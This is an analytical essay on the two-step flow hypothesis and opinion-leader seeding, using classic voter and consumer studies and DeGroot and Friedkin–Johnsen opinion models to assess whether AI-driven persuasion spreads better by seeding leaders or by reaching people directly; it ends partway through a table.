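# Two-step flow and opinion-leader seeding as a model of how AI-generated persuasion spreads

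## What are two-step flow, opinion leaders and seeding?

The two-step flow of communication is the hypothesis that influence passes from the mass media to opinion leaders, people whose views carry unusual weight in their own social circle, and then from those leaders to everyone else through ordinary conversation. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, with Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet, proposed it in 1944 in *The People's Choice*, a study of how voters in one Ohio county made up their minds during a presidential election. Much of the earlier thinking about propaganda had followed what scholars call the "magic bullet" or "hypodermic" theory, in which a message affects every member of the audience directly and in much the same way.

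If the two-step flow hypothesis is right, someone who wants to change a population's opinion could deliver a message to a few chosen people and rely on them to pass it on, which is known as seeding. The alternative is to broadcast the message directly to everyone, or to a large unselected part of the population. AI systems can now write persuasive text and hold persuasive conversations cheaply, so anyone assessing the risk of mass manipulation needs to know which route would persuade more people. The two-step flow seems to favour seeding, but how far it does depends on what the original studies measured, which was less than their fame suggests.

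### Erie County, 1940

Lazarsfeld's team chose Erie County, which had about 43,000 people and lay between Cleveland and Toledo, to follow the contest between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. Lowery and De Fleur (1983) describe the design in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*. In May, interviewers visited every fourth house, and from these visits the team selected about 3,000 people who together resembled the county's population. It then drew four matched groups of 600 from them. One group, the main panel, was interviewed seven times between May and November. The other three were controls, interviewed again only in July, August or October. The team used them to check whether repeated questioning changed people's answers, and found that it made little difference.

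The researchers set out to measure how the print and radio campaign affected votes, and they found that it converted very few people. About half of the voters had already decided in May, and only about 8 percent, or roughly fifty people in a panel of 600, switched from one candidate to the other. In the campaign's last twelve days, 54 percent of respondents heard at least one political talk on the radio and 51 percent read at least one front-page campaign story, but these were largely the same people, and many others ignored the campaign altogether.

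The researchers had not planned to study conversation, but when interviewers asked people what political communication they had recently come across, they mentioned talks with friends, relatives and acquaintances much more often than radio or print. The researchers revised their plans midway and collected what data they could on these conversations. They concluded that "ideas often flow from radio and print to the opinion leaders", who followed the campaign closely, and from them to people who followed it less.

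They also explained why talk might persuade better than print, and their explanation has held up well. Conversation reaches uninterested people, who skip campaign coverage. A friend who brings up the election seems to have no agenda, whereas a campaign speaker obviously has one. A friend can also adjust to objections as they come up. And people earn some approval by agreeing with a friend, but not by agreeing with a newspaper.

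The evidence for the hypothesis was thin. Elihu Katz, who later became Lazarsfeld's co-author, said in a lecture, *His Master's Voice* (Katz, 2022), that it rested on the testimony of people who classed themselves as influential or influenced. The team had not interviewed both parties to a conversation. Katz also states the finding more modestly than the textbooks do, saying that voters who changed their minds credited other people about as often as they credited radio or newspapers. People can talk about politics more than they read about it without the talk changing their votes.

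### Decatur, 1945

Lazarsfeld's next study was meant to fill this gap. Kollár (2015), in *Decatur*, describes how it came about. The publisher Macfadden owned *True Story*, a magazine whose readers were mostly women with little schooling and low incomes, and advertisers had little interest in reaching them. Lazarsfeld had reported that every social stratum has its own opinion leaders and that they often read magazines. If so, an advertisement in *True Story* might reach well beyond the magazine's readers. So Macfadden was, in effect, interested in seeding. It paid $20,000 and asked only that the study be about women.

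The team listed 28 Midwestern cities of 50,000 to 80,000 people, removed the suburban ones, compared the rest on 36 social indicators and chose Decatur, Illinois, as the most representative. Interviewers questioned 718 women over the age of 16, in waves in June, August and December 1945, about household shopping, fashion, public affairs and films. On public affairs, according to Lingua Franca's *Do the People Choose?*, interviewers asked each woman whether anybody had recently sought her opinion, whether she had recently changed it, and whom she trusted to keep up with the news. They then tried to find the people she had named, so that this time they would hear from both sides of a conversation.

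A woman counted as an opinion leader in an area if she said in two interviews that someone had recently asked her advice on it, or if she said so in one and also considered herself more sought after than other women. The shopping leaders, whom Kollár describes in detail, were spread across status levels rather than concentrated in an elite. Leaders made up 27 percent of women of high social status and 21 percent of those of low status. Experience and sociability mattered more. Of married women under 45 with two or more children, 38 percent were leaders, about twice the share in other stages of life, and sociable women were about two and a half times as likely to be leaders as unsociable ones. Two-thirds of the 66 leaders whom the researchers could match with a follower had the same status as that follower.

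Together, these percentages mean that nearly a quarter of the women in the sample were shopping leaders. By the Decatur definition, a city has thousands of opinion leaders, so reaching "the opinion leaders" of a population means reaching far more than a handful of people.

The book on the study, Katz and Lazarsfeld's *Personal Influence* (1955), took ten years to appear. It made a general case for the part that people play in the flow of mass communication. After several more studies, Katz's *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) called the hypothesis "largely corroborated and considerably refined." The sociologist Todd Gitlin strongly disagreed. In *Media Sociology* (1978), he went back to the Decatur numbers on public affairs and found that 58 percent of the opinion changes had involved no personal contact that the women could remember. He argued that this discredits the two-step flow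 and fits the old hypodermic theory better.

That seems too strong. The remaining 42 percent is a lot of personal contact, and the hypothesis as first worded claimed only that ideas "often" take this route. By Kollár's account, personal influence played a part in about a third of the changes in what women bought, so on this rough comparison it mattered at least as much in politics as in shopping. Another figure that Gitlin recovered is more damaging. When interviewers traced the people whom respondents had named as influencing them, only 37 percent confirmed it for public affairs, compared with 71 percent for shopping and 61 percent for fashion. Of those named as having been influenced on public affairs, 38 percent agreed. Either people forget political conversations quickly or they misjudge who influenced whom, and in both cases self-reports are a weak basis for a theory of political persuasion.

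The researchers in Erie County and Decatur asked people where their opinions had come from. They did not run an experiment, such as giving a message to leaders in one town and to everybody in another and comparing the towns. These classic studies therefore support the claim that people influence one another, but they provide little evidence about whether seeding works better than broadcasting.

### More than two steps

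Katz himself came to think the original model needed several corrections. The roles of leader and follower are mostly interchangeable, since someone who gives advice on one occasion takes it on the next. Influence tends to come from equals, and some people don't belong to any network of conversation. Influence also probably passes through more than two steps.

Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, cite a 1987 study by Brown and Reingen of word-of-mouth recommendations, in which 90 percent of the chains ran over more than one step and 38 percent involved at least four people. In the two-step diagram, influence runs only from the media to leaders and from leaders to followers, whereas Watts and Dodds draw it running in either direction between connected people and continuing for many steps, a pattern usually called multi-step flow.

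Followers also see the media for themselves. They already did in Decatur, and online platforms have increased this direct exposure so much that the political scientists Bennett and Manheim proposed a "one-step flow". *The Two-Step Flow Theory in the Digital Age (2005–2025)* (2025), a review of about 60 studies, finds direct, two-step and longer routes operating side by side. This complicates the case for seeding, because a broadcast also reaches opinion leaders, who can then talk about it. It therefore gets some of the benefit of the second step without targeting them.

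A study of doctors in four Midwestern towns shows how different sources can matter at different stages of a decision. In the 1950s the drug company Pfizer invited Katz and his colleagues to find out how physicians came to prescribe a new antibiotic. The team took the dates of first prescriptions from pharmacy records instead of relying on memory. The doctors whom colleagues most often named as friends were the earliest to adopt the drug. Katz recalls that the company's representative brought the first news, colleagues then exchanged opinions, and a journal article served as confirmation. He also warns that influential people may lead the resistance to a change, a point that enthusiasts for seeding tend to leave out.

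### Neighbours, celebrities and influencers

Katz and Lazarsfeld defined opinion leaders, in a passage Watts and Dodds quote, as "the individuals who were likely to influence other persons in their immediate environment". The word "leader" is misleading, because such a person may run nothing and be little known outside their own circle. Watts and Dodds therefore exclude newspaper columnists, critics and media personalities. They write that Oprah Winfrey may well sway public opinion, but that this is a question about media influence, because it reaches people through an organised medium and not through acquaintance. Early studies counted someone as an "influential" if they directly influenced more than three or four peers, and later market research set the threshold as high as 14, which is still far fewer people than a celebrity reaches.

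Online influencers, people with large followings on social media, have a broadcaster's audience but talk like a friend and answer comments. Harff, Stehr and Schmuck (2025), in *Revisiting opinion leadership in the digital realm*, argue that influencers are a hybrid type, "proximal mass opinion leaders", who reach a mass audience while exerting what feels like interpersonal influence between equals. The typology doesn't measure how much influencers persuade, but it identifies what one would need to measure. A follower may feel close to an influencer who doesn't know the follower exists, and the 2025 review lists this difference between online and face-to-face trust among the limits of the original theory.

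The distinction affects how we interpret evidence. If a message spreads after a celebrity endorses it, that doesn't support the two-step flow in its original sense, because the celebrity may have acted as another broadcaster. A failed celebrity endorsement is also little evidence of how much neighbours can influence each other.

### Reach, trust and persuasion

Researchers use "social network" to mean a set of people and the ties between them, online or offline. A tie means only that one person can hear from another. Trust is how much weight the hearer gives to what they hear, and it varies widely between ties. An opinion leader is someone many people listen to, or someone a few people listen to closely.

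People also tend to be connected to others like themselves, a pattern called homophily. The Decatur pairs of shopping leaders and followers with the same status are an example. Homophily may help seeding, because people take advice from those who share their problems. The Decatur researchers explained the pairs this way, saying that a woman looking for advice wants someone with a similar budget. But homophily may also confine a message, since a leader whose friends are all alike has few ways to pass it to anyone else.

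Reach means who sees a message, and persuasion means who changes their mind because of it. A message can easily reach many people and persuade few of them. In Erie County, more than half the respondents heard a political talk on the radio in the final days of the campaign, while 8 percent switched candidates over the whole campaign. Counts of views, shares and reposts measure reach, so even a million of them don't show that a message persuaded anyone.

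The direct effect, ε, is how far a message moves the opinion of an ordinary person it reaches directly. The leader effect, δ, is how far it moves an opinion leader it reaches directly. The 1940 data give a reason to suspect that δ is smaller than ε, even if leaders pay more attention. Nearly two-thirds of the voters with a great deal of interest in the election had settled on their choice by May, as Lowery and De Fleur report, and opinion leaders come disproportionately from the interested. They hear more messages and may be harder to move with any one of them. To pass the message on, a leader who has been moved still has to bring the subject up, repeat the message in something like its original form, and find listeners who trust them on it.

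### Where AI enters the flow

AI can take three different places in this picture, and they rely on trust in different ways.

AI can write the messages that a human opinion leader passes on to followers who already know and trust that leader. This changes the message's quality and production cost, and perhaps how well it suits the leader, but does nothing to make the leader willing to repeat it. In this case the two-step flow applies in its original form, including Katz's warning about leaders who resist.

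AI can also act as the opinion leader by running a fake persona, an account that presents itself as a person with a history, opinions and friends. Nobody trusts the account at first, so the operator has to build that trust. The account may gain a following and become an influencer of sorts. It is much less clear whether it can become an opinion leader in the Decatur sense, someone whose advice people seek because they know how she runs her household.

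AI can also talk to each person directly, as a chatbot does. Like a broadcast, a chatbot reaches its audience with no human in between, but it has at least one of the advantages that Lazarsfeld's team attributed to personal conversation, because it can answer objections as they arise. It does less well on the others, since people who don't care about politics may never start the conversation, and a machine's approval probably matters less than a friend's. Direct AI persuasion could make opinion leaders unnecessary if conversation persuaded people in 1940 through its flexibility, but they would remain important if it persuaded people through the relationship between the speakers.

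A single campaign could combine these, for example by using fake personas to win over real opinion leaders. But evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others. An experiment in which a chatbot changes minds shows that AI can persuade people directly, but it does not show whether they would pass the argument on.

### Three fair comparisons

The claim that seeding works better than broadcasting can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about it comes from comparing different kinds of quantities. Three comparisons are fair, each for a different purpose.

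- *Equal effect per person reached.* The message moves a leader exactly as far as it moves anyone else (δ = ε), and seeding the leaders competes with a broadcast to everybody. This isolates what the leaders' position in the network is worth.
- *Equal number of people contacted.* A given number of leaders competes with the same number of people chosen without regard to their standing. This is what someone would want to know if contacts were the scarce resource.
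- *Equal money.* Each side spends the same budget, and leaders may cost more to contact and win over than other people do. For assessing a real threat, this is usually the comparison that counts.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A town of 10,000 people has 100 opinion leaders. A message persuades 5 percent of the people it reaches directly, leaders included. Each persuaded leader persuades two more people, while persuaded non-leaders keep quiet. Contacting one leader then persuades an average of 0.05 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.15 people. Contacting a random resident, who has a 1 percent chance of being a leader, persuades an average of 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.051. In the last row of the table, a leader costs ten times as much to contact as a random resident.

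| Comparison | Seeding | Direct contact |
|---|---|---|
| Equal effect per person reached | 100 leaders: 15 persuaded | all 10,000 residents: 510 persuaded |
| Equal number contacted | 100 leaders: 15 persuaded | 100 random residents: about 5 persuaded |
| Equal money | 100 leaders: 15 persuaded | 1,000 random residents: 51 persuaded |

Seeding therefore persuades far fewer people in the first comparison, three times as many in the second, and fewer in the third, although the leaders and their influence stay the same. These figures ignore the few people who would be persuaded twice. With these numbers and equal budgets, seeding persuades more people only if contacting a leader costs less than about 2.9 times as much as contacting anyone else.

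AI is likely to lower the cost of writing to, or talking with, each additional ordinary person. It does much less to secure a local leader's cooperation, which depends on relationships and reputation. Where that is so, AI makes recruiting a leader more expensive relative to reaching ordinary people directly, and the leader must be correspondingly more influential for seeding to be worth the money.

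## When does the DeGroot model favour leaders over a broadcast?

To work out how influential a leader has to be, we need a model of how people respond to the opinions they hear. The simplest useful one comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who in 1974 described a group whose members repeatedly average one another's opinions. People don't do exactly this, but in his model the choice between seeding and broadcasting has an exact answer, and we can easily see which facts about trust it depends on.

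### How the group comes to agree

Put opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means full support for some candidate, and let x_i(t) be person i's opinion after t rounds of conversation. The trust weight W_ij is the share of attention that person i gives to person j's opinion. Each person's weights sum to one, and people can give some of that weight to themselves. In every round, each person's new opinion is the weighted average of the opinions they listen to. With all the opinions in a list x and all the weights in a table W, the rule is

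x(t+1) = W x(t).

Averaging neighbours' opinions is sensible for a single round. Golub and Jackson (2010) note in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that a person who hears several independent estimates, and weights each by how precise they believe it to be, is doing what probability theory recommends under standard assumptions. The averaging becomes naive from the second round, because a neighbour's opinion then already contains other people's opinions, possibly including one's own, but people in the model still treat everything they hear as new.

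Opinions always settle on a single value if two conditions hold. First, some chain of listening must lead from every person to every other. Second, opinions must not circulate forever, as they would between two people who each adopt the other's latest view and ignore their own. One person who gives some weight to their own current opinion is enough to prevent this. The range of opinions then shrinks towards zero, because somebody at the bottom listens to somebody higher and moves up, while somebody at the top moves down.

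The value they agree on is a weighted average of where they all started:

consensus = s_1 x_1(0) + s_2 x_2(0) + … + s_n x_n(0).

Here s_i is person i's influence weight, and the influence weights sum to one. The form of this equation isn't surprising, since averaging averages again and again only produces another average. To find the weights, notice that the group ends up in the same place whether we start the clock now or one round later. The weights must therefore give the same answer for the opinions x(0) as for the opinions W x(0), whatever x(0) happens to be, and this is only possible if

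s_j = s_1 W_1j + s_2 W_2j + … + s_n W_nj.

A person's influence is the attention they receive, weighted by each listener's own influence. Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links pointing to them, uses a closely related measure. When ties are mutual and everyone divides their attention equally among their contacts, a person's influence is proportional to their number of contacts.

### Comparing the two routes

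Suppose a broadcast raises everybody's starting opinion by ε. Because the influence weights sum to one, the consensus rises by exactly ε, and all the conversation afterwards neither adds to the effect nor takes away from it. Seeding raises the leaders' starting opinions by δ and leaves everyone else's alone, so the consensus rises by δ × S, where S is the sum of the leaders' influence weights. Seeding moves the population further only if

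δ × S > ε, or equivalently δ/ε > 1/S.

S can't be larger than 1. So if a message moves a leader exactly as far as it moves anyone else, seeding never beats a broadcast to everyone, in any network, however dominant the leaders are. As with the "one-step flow", this is because a broadcast reaches the leaders too.

That leaves two possible arguments for seeding. Leaders might be easier to move than other people, or they might be worth seeding because there are so few of them to contact. For the second argument, take k leaders in a population of n. Seeding one leader moves the consensus by δ × S/k on average, and contacting one random person moves it by ε/n. A leader is therefore worth

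(δ/ε) × S ÷ (k/n)

random contacts. This is the leaders' share of influence divided by their share of the population, with an adjustment for how easily they move. On a budget too small to reach everyone, seeding is better value as long as a leader costs less than that many ordinary contacts.

### Ten leaders and ninety followers

An invented town of 100 people makes this concrete. Each follower gives a total weight a to the ten leaders, split equally, and the rest to followers, including themselves. Each leader gives a total weight b to the followers, also split equally, and the rest to leaders. The leaders' combined influence S then has two sources: the attention that leaders keep among themselves, which counts in proportion to S, and the attention that followers give them, which counts in proportion to 1 − S. So

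S = (1 − b) × S + a × (1 − S), which gives S = a/(a + b).

Let a be 0.4 and b be 0.1. Then S = 0.8, so the leaders, who are a tenth of the town, hold 80 percent of the influence. They have this much influence even though followers give them less than half of their attention, because the leaders hardly listen to the followers.

Now suppose everyone starts at 50 and a message moves each person who sees it up 5 points. A broadcast puts the whole town at 55, where it stays. Seeding puts the leaders at 55 and leaves the followers at 50. After one round the leaders average 54.5 and the followers 52, and after two rounds they average 54.25 and 53. They eventually meet at 54. The leaders lose a point because they listen a little to the followers, who never saw the message.

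So at equal effect per person, the broadcast moves the town by 5 points and seeding moves it by 4. Seeding does better only if leaders move more than 1 + b/a = 1.25 times as far as other people. That is a modest requirement, but there was a hint in the 1940 data that leaders may be harder to move. If leaders moved only half as far as others, seeding would move the town by 2 points.

Contacting ten leaders achieves four-fifths of what contacting a hundred people achieves, so contacting one leader has as much effect as contacting eight random people. Seeding is therefore better value if contacting a leader costs less than eight times as much as contacting a random person.

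These results depend heavily on a and b. The table shows the same town with other weights. The message moves everyone it reaches by 5 points, so a broadcast always shifts the consensus by 5 points.

| Followers' weight on leaders (a) | Leaders' weight on followers (b) | Leaders' influence (S) | Shift from seeding, in points | δ/ε at which seeding matches a broadcast | Random contacts one leader is worth |
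|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 1.25 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.7 |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 1.25 | 8 |

If followers give leaders only 2 percent of their attention, and leaders go on listening to followers as before, there is little case for seeding. Leaders would have to move six times as far as anyone else, or cost less than 1.7 ordinary contacts. The last row has the same 2 percent but gives the original result, because the leaders there also listen proportionally less to followers and S depends only on the ratio of a to b, though the town takes far longer to agree. Surveys that ask people how much they trust opinion leaders measure something like a, but one can't calculate S from that without knowing whom the leaders listen to.

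The number of leaders doesn't appear in S = a/(a + b). If the invented town had 25 leaders (roughly the Decatur proportion) instead of ten, and a and b stayed the same, the leaders would still hold 80 percent of the influence, but each would be worth only 3.2 random contacts.

The result also depends heavily on whether the broadcast moves leaders. Of the broadcast's 5 points in the first row, 4 come from the ten leaders and 1 from the ninety followers. If leaders ignored mass messages, the broadcast would achieve only 1 point, and seeding would do better if it moved leaders more than a quarter as far as the broadcast moves followers. One leader would then count for as much as 36 followers. In Erie County, opinion leaders followed the campaign more closely than other people, which suggests that a broadcast would at least reach them.

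### What cheaper contact does to the comparison

Suppose that in the town in the first row, an ordinary contact costs $1 and winning over a leader costs $4. Seeding all ten leaders costs $40 and moves the town by 4 points. Spending the same $40 on random residents moves it by 2 points, so seeding is the better choice on a tight budget.

Then AI cuts the cost of an ordinary contact to 10 cents but leaves the cost of winning over a leader unchanged. A leader is still worth eight ordinary contacts but now costs as much as forty, so random contact moves the consensus five times as far per dollar. Reaching everybody in town costs $10 and moves the consensus by 5 points, which is further than $40 of seeding can move it. Seeding would regain its advantage per dollar only if AI also cut the cost of winning over a leader to less than 80 cents.

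Even that would only help a campaign that couldn't afford to reach most people. There are ten leaders, and once all of them have heard the message, seeding can't add anything more. A campaign that can contact more than 80 random residents out of 100 does better than seeding could even if leaders cost nothing. Seeding reduces the number of contacts a campaign needs, so it is much less useful when contacts cost almost nothing, unless AI also makes leaders easier to persuade.

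Contacts can be scarce for reasons other than money, so I don't think this proves that AI makes opinion leaders irrelevant.

Platforms limit how many messages an account can send, and every additional message is another chance for someone to notice the campaign. When these constraints limit a campaign, messaging one leader may still be worth as much as messaging eight strangers, even if the text costs nothing to generate.

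Repeating the message doesn't change whether leaders or a broadcast shift opinion more, because in this model each repetition has the same effect as the first message on either route. A platform's own AI could have a more persistent effect than either route. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) treats a system that edits users' posts as an "invisible neighbor" to everyone. In its simulations, the long-run shift in opinion is up to 8.9 times the bias of a single round of edits.

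### A few seeds in a very large population

Ten seeds is a large share of a hundred people. The organisers of a campaign aimed at a country might hope to need only a few dozen, and Golub and Jackson's main theorem helps show whether that could be enough.

Golub and Jackson asked whether people who naively average each other's estimates can find the truth. Everyone starts with an estimate that equals the truth plus an independent error that is zero on average. Golub and Jackson call a society "wise" if its consensus gets arbitrarily close to the truth as the population grows, and they prove that this happens if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks towards zero. Independent errors cancel in an average over many people, but if one person keeps 10 percent of the influence however large the society gets, 10 percent of that person's error stays in the consensus.

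The same condition limits seeding. The total influence of a fixed number of seeds can't exceed that number times the largest individual weight, so in a wise society it also shrinks towards zero as the population grows. Take a town of 10,000 people where ties are mutual, everyone gives their contacts equal attention, and the average person has 20 contacts. If the ten best-connected residents have 500 contacts each, each has 500/200,000, or 0.25 percent, of the influence. Moving all ten by 5 points moves the town by an eighth of a point. In a city of a million with the same pattern of ties, ten such people would hold 0.025 percent of the influence between them. Each would still have as much influence as 25 randomly chosen residents, but ten would be too few to move the city's opinion noticeably.

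The term "wise" is slightly misleading, because a wise society has no protection against a broadcast. The theorem relies on people's errors being independent, and a broadcast adds the same error to everyone's opinion. If it shifts each starting opinion by ε, the crowd converges on the truth plus ε. So in a very large wise society, a broadcast has its full effect, while seeding a handful of people barely moves the consensus.

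A network can be wise and still have a powerful class of leaders. If we scale the invented town up to 1,000 leaders and 9,000 followers, with a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, no leader has more than 0.08 percent of the influence, but together the leaders still have 80 percent. Someone would have to win over most of the thousand leaders to use that influence.

A small, fixed number of people can sway a population of any size only if they keep enough of its attention as it grows. Golub and Jackson's example is a single leader to whom everyone listens. If each follower gives the leader weight a, and the leader gives weight b to all the followers together, the leader's influence is a/(a + b) whether there are a hundred followers or a hundred million. The influence also persists if a shrinks as the society grows, provided b shrinks at least as fast. But a person to whom a whole country listens is hardly an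 opinion leader in the Decatur sense, so the case in which a few seeds can move a nation is one that Watts and Dodds would class as media influence.

A person can also keep a large share of influence without being popular. In another of Golub and Jackson's examples, people stand in a line, and each gives most of their attention to the person ahead and a little to the person behind. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the person at the front, who mostly listens to themselves, ends up with about 89 percent of the influence in a long line, although only one other person listens to them directly. Counting followers would miss this person. Golub and Jackson's guarantee that a society is wise requires two conditions together: no small group may receive vastly more attention from outside than it gives back, and small groups must spread at least some of their attention across the bulk of society. The front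 of the line violates the second condition.

The theorem also assumes that everybody starts with an opinion, but on a new issue most people may have none. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends the DeGroot model to this case. In the extended model, the network divides into territories, one around each person who started with an opinion, and that person's influence is roughly their territory's share of all the ties in the network. If only ten people know about an obscure local candidate, those ten hold all of the influence, even in a network that would otherwise be wise. I think this is the most favourable case for seeding in the DeGroot framework.

 

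### Do people average like this?

Economists have tested DeGroot updating in the laboratory, mostly with guessing games. The largest contrast comes from *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020), which reports the same game played by 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka and 350 students at a selective university in Mexico City. The experimenters showed participants two bags, one with five yellow balls and two blue, the other with the numbers reversed, and picked one at random. Each participant got a private clue that was right with probability 5/7 and guessed which bag had been picked. They then saw the guesses of their neighbours in a seven-person network and guessed again, for six rounds on average.

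Because people report a colour rather than a number, the DeGroot rule here becomes "go with the majority of your own and your neighbours' last guesses". A Bayesian instead draws every inference that probability theory allows, and so doesn't count the same clue twice. The two types behave differently in what the paper calls a clan, a group whose members each have more links inside it than outside. Once all the members of a DeGroot clan agree, they never change their guess. When clans had agreed on the wrong colour and Bayesians would have switched, they stayed wrong 94.6 percent of the time in India and 30.3 percent in Mexico. Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimate that about 10 percent of the Indian villagers and 50 percent of the Mexican students were Bayesian, both with wide margins of error.

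*A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2024) corrected one of the original paper's propositions, on when a Bayesian should copy a better-informed neighbour. The correction leaves the experimental results unchanged, but it means a few dominant people would determine what a group of Bayesians believes in fewer networks.

The share of people who are Bayesian matters for seeding because the leaders' extra influence comes largely from repetition. In the ten-leader town, each follower hears a leader's view again from other followers, who also got it from the leaders, and everyone counts it as new information each time. If all 100 residents were Bayesians with equally good information and could trace where each opinion came from, the ten leaders would have 10 percent of the influence instead of 80 percent. Other experiments also find that people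 overlook repetition. In *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2019), people in groups of 40 guessed in turn, and the groups learned better when each person could see fewer of the earlier guesses, since the additional guesses mostly repeated the same information.

The DeGroot model's best-known prediction, that everyone eventually agrees, does badly in these experiments. The villagers who followed the DeGroot rule most closely were also the ones who contradicted this prediction, because a clan stuck on the wrong colour permanently disagrees with the rest of the network. Whether people reach consensus depends on what they can tell each other. Small shifts in opinion pass from person to person if people exchange exact opinions, but if they exchange only yes or no, a shift that doesn't change anyone's answer is lost. Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated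 the yes-or-no rule on the real social networks of 75 Indian villages and found that 20 to 25 percent of people got stuck on average, and more than 45 percent in the worst village. *Local Signals, Global Stakes* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2025) also reports "small stubborn pockets of incorrect beliefs" in laboratory networks, and less agreement on the correct action in larger networks with fewer local connections.

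This probably hurts seeding more than broadcasting, because a message that starts with leaders outside a closed group may never get in, whereas a broadcast starts inside every group at once. But a broadcast that moves everyone by 5 points may not change any local majority, and then its effect disappears too.

The evidence on the influence of central people is mixed. *Learning in Networks* (Choi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared three networks of 40 people. The network with a few highly connected celebrities was the most likely to sustain a wrong consensus, and the one split into communities was the most likely to stay divided in opinion. DeGroot updating predicts both patterns, and the first is a small-scale version of Golub and Jackson's case in which prominent leaders lead a crowd astray.

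In *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026) looked more closely at individual behaviour, in networks of 18 people, and found that neither the DeGroot model nor the Bayesian one fits. Participants whose first guess put them in a local minority tended to stick with it when the model predicted they would switch. They also copied well-placed neighbours much less than they should have. In some networks one person could see everyone's guesses, so that person's second guess was far better informed than anyone else's, but many participants who disagreed with it kept their own answer. Connecting everyone to a central person therefore helped the group less than theory suggests, and these networks failed to improve even when more participants had received correct clues.

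The same experiment gives the clearest evidence against fixed trust. In one version, the researchers gave the central person no private clue and told everyone so. That person then had no first impression to defend, and participants who disagreed with them became more willing to follow. In the original version, participants were also more likely to copy a central person they had just seen change their mind. If this carries over to politics, a leader's influence depends on whether followers believe the leader has weighed the evidence, and is not a fixed property of the network. It could fall quickly if followers learned that a campaign had recruited the leader.

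We can learn little about limited attention from these experiments. A person in the DeGroot model who has 500 contacts takes in all 500 opinions every round, and both Chandrasekhar and colleagues and Agranov and colleagues kept earlier guesses in front of participants so that memory wouldn't matter. In puzzle-solving experiments that began in the 1950s, which Agranov and colleagues review, people in central positions often performed worse when they had a lot of information to process. This suggests that opinion leaders who hear from everyone may have little attention left for a new message. But ordinary people who receive large numbers of AI messages may also stop reading them, which would lower ε for every broadcaster.

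The DeGroot model does worse with simulated populations of AI agents than with people, which makes it harder to test seeding on them. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, put 20 AI agents in a network, assigned them opinions for, against or neutral on topics such as bitcoin and veganism, and had them exchange messages for 80 rounds. The agents usually came to agree, but predictions based on the influence weights of whether the group would end up for, against or neutral were right 32 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Groups drifted towards the underlying model's own leaning, against bitcoin and in favour of veganism, largely regardless of their starting opinions. The main experiments used Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and inexpensive Google model, though the team saw similar biases in others. A simulated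 town of such agents could make seeding look useless or unstoppable depending on whether the message matched the underlying model's leaning.

For human populations, the hardest finding to fit into the DeGroot model is that people hold on to their first guess. Giving everyone more weight on their own current opinion doesn't help much, because followers in the model still give way eventually. In the ten-leader town, it would shrink a and b in the same proportion, so S would stay at 0.8 and the town would only take longer to agree. Agranov and colleagues tried adding this self-weight, and weights that change over time, but neither version matched their data, in which many participants never gave way.

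## What changes when people hold on to their own views?

A small change to the DeGroot model allows for people who never give way. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published it in 1990. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people still average the opinions they listen to, but in every round they also return to the opinion they started with. The weight a person keeps on that original opinion is their stubbornness, λ. If everyone is equally stubborn, the rule is

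x(t+1) = λ x(0) + (1 − λ) W x(t).

At λ = 0 this is the DeGroot model, and at λ = 1 nobody's opinion is influenced by anyone else's. Self-weight in the DeGroot model differs from λ because it ties people only to their current opinion, not to their initial one.

Opinions settle once another round changes nothing, which happens at

x* = λ x(0) + λ(1 − λ) W x(0) + λ(1 − λ)² W² x(0) + …

A person's final opinion is therefore a blend of their own starting opinion, the starting opinions of the people they listen to, those of the people listened to in turn, and so on. If λ is 0.3, the first three sources get weights of 30, 21 and about 15 percent, and influence travels 2.3 steps on average. In the DeGroot model, influence travels without limit, which is how leaders build up so much of it.

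Stubborn people also keep disagreeing. The psychologist Robert Abelson noticed that a very broad class of models led to universal agreement, and wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get the lasting divisions of real communities. One answer is that people stay attached to their original views. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), experiments have validated the Friedkin–Johnsen model in small and medium-sized groups. Most models of opinion lack such validation.

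### The ten-leader town with stubborn residents

Suppose everyone in the town of ten leaders and ninety followers has λ = 0.3. Followers again give leaders 40 percent of their attention (a = 0.4), and leaders give followers 10 percent (b = 0.1). A message moves the leaders' original opinions by δ and reaches nobody else. If L and F are the final shifts of leaders and followers, then

L = 0.3δ + 0.7 × (0.9L + 0.1F)

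F = 0.7 × (0.4L + 0.6F).

The solution is L = 0.89δ and F = 0.43δ. Averaged over the hundred residents, opinion moves by 0.48δ, compared with 0.8δ in the DeGroot model. A broadcast that moves everyone's original opinion by ε still moves the average by ε, because the neighbours who might have pulled a person back have moved just as far. To match a broadcast, seeding must therefore move leaders' original opinions about 2.1 times as far as the broadcast moves everyone's, up from 1.25 times in the DeGroot model. Contacting one leader now has the same effect as 4.8 random contacts, down from 8.

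For any town of this kind, the shift from seeding is

δ × [(1 − g) × S + g × p], where g = λ / (λ + (1 − λ)(a + b)).

S is the leaders' influence in the DeGroot model, and p is their share of the population. As people become more stubborn, g rises from 0 to 1 and the leaders' weight falls from S to p. When g reaches 1, the leaders influence no one's opinions but their own. The table applies this to the four towns from earlier.

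| Followers' weight on leaders (a) | Leaders' weight on followers (b) | Shift from seeding, λ = 0 | Shift from seeding, λ = 0.3 | δ/ε at which seeding matches a broadcast, λ = 0.3 | Random contacts one leader is worth, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
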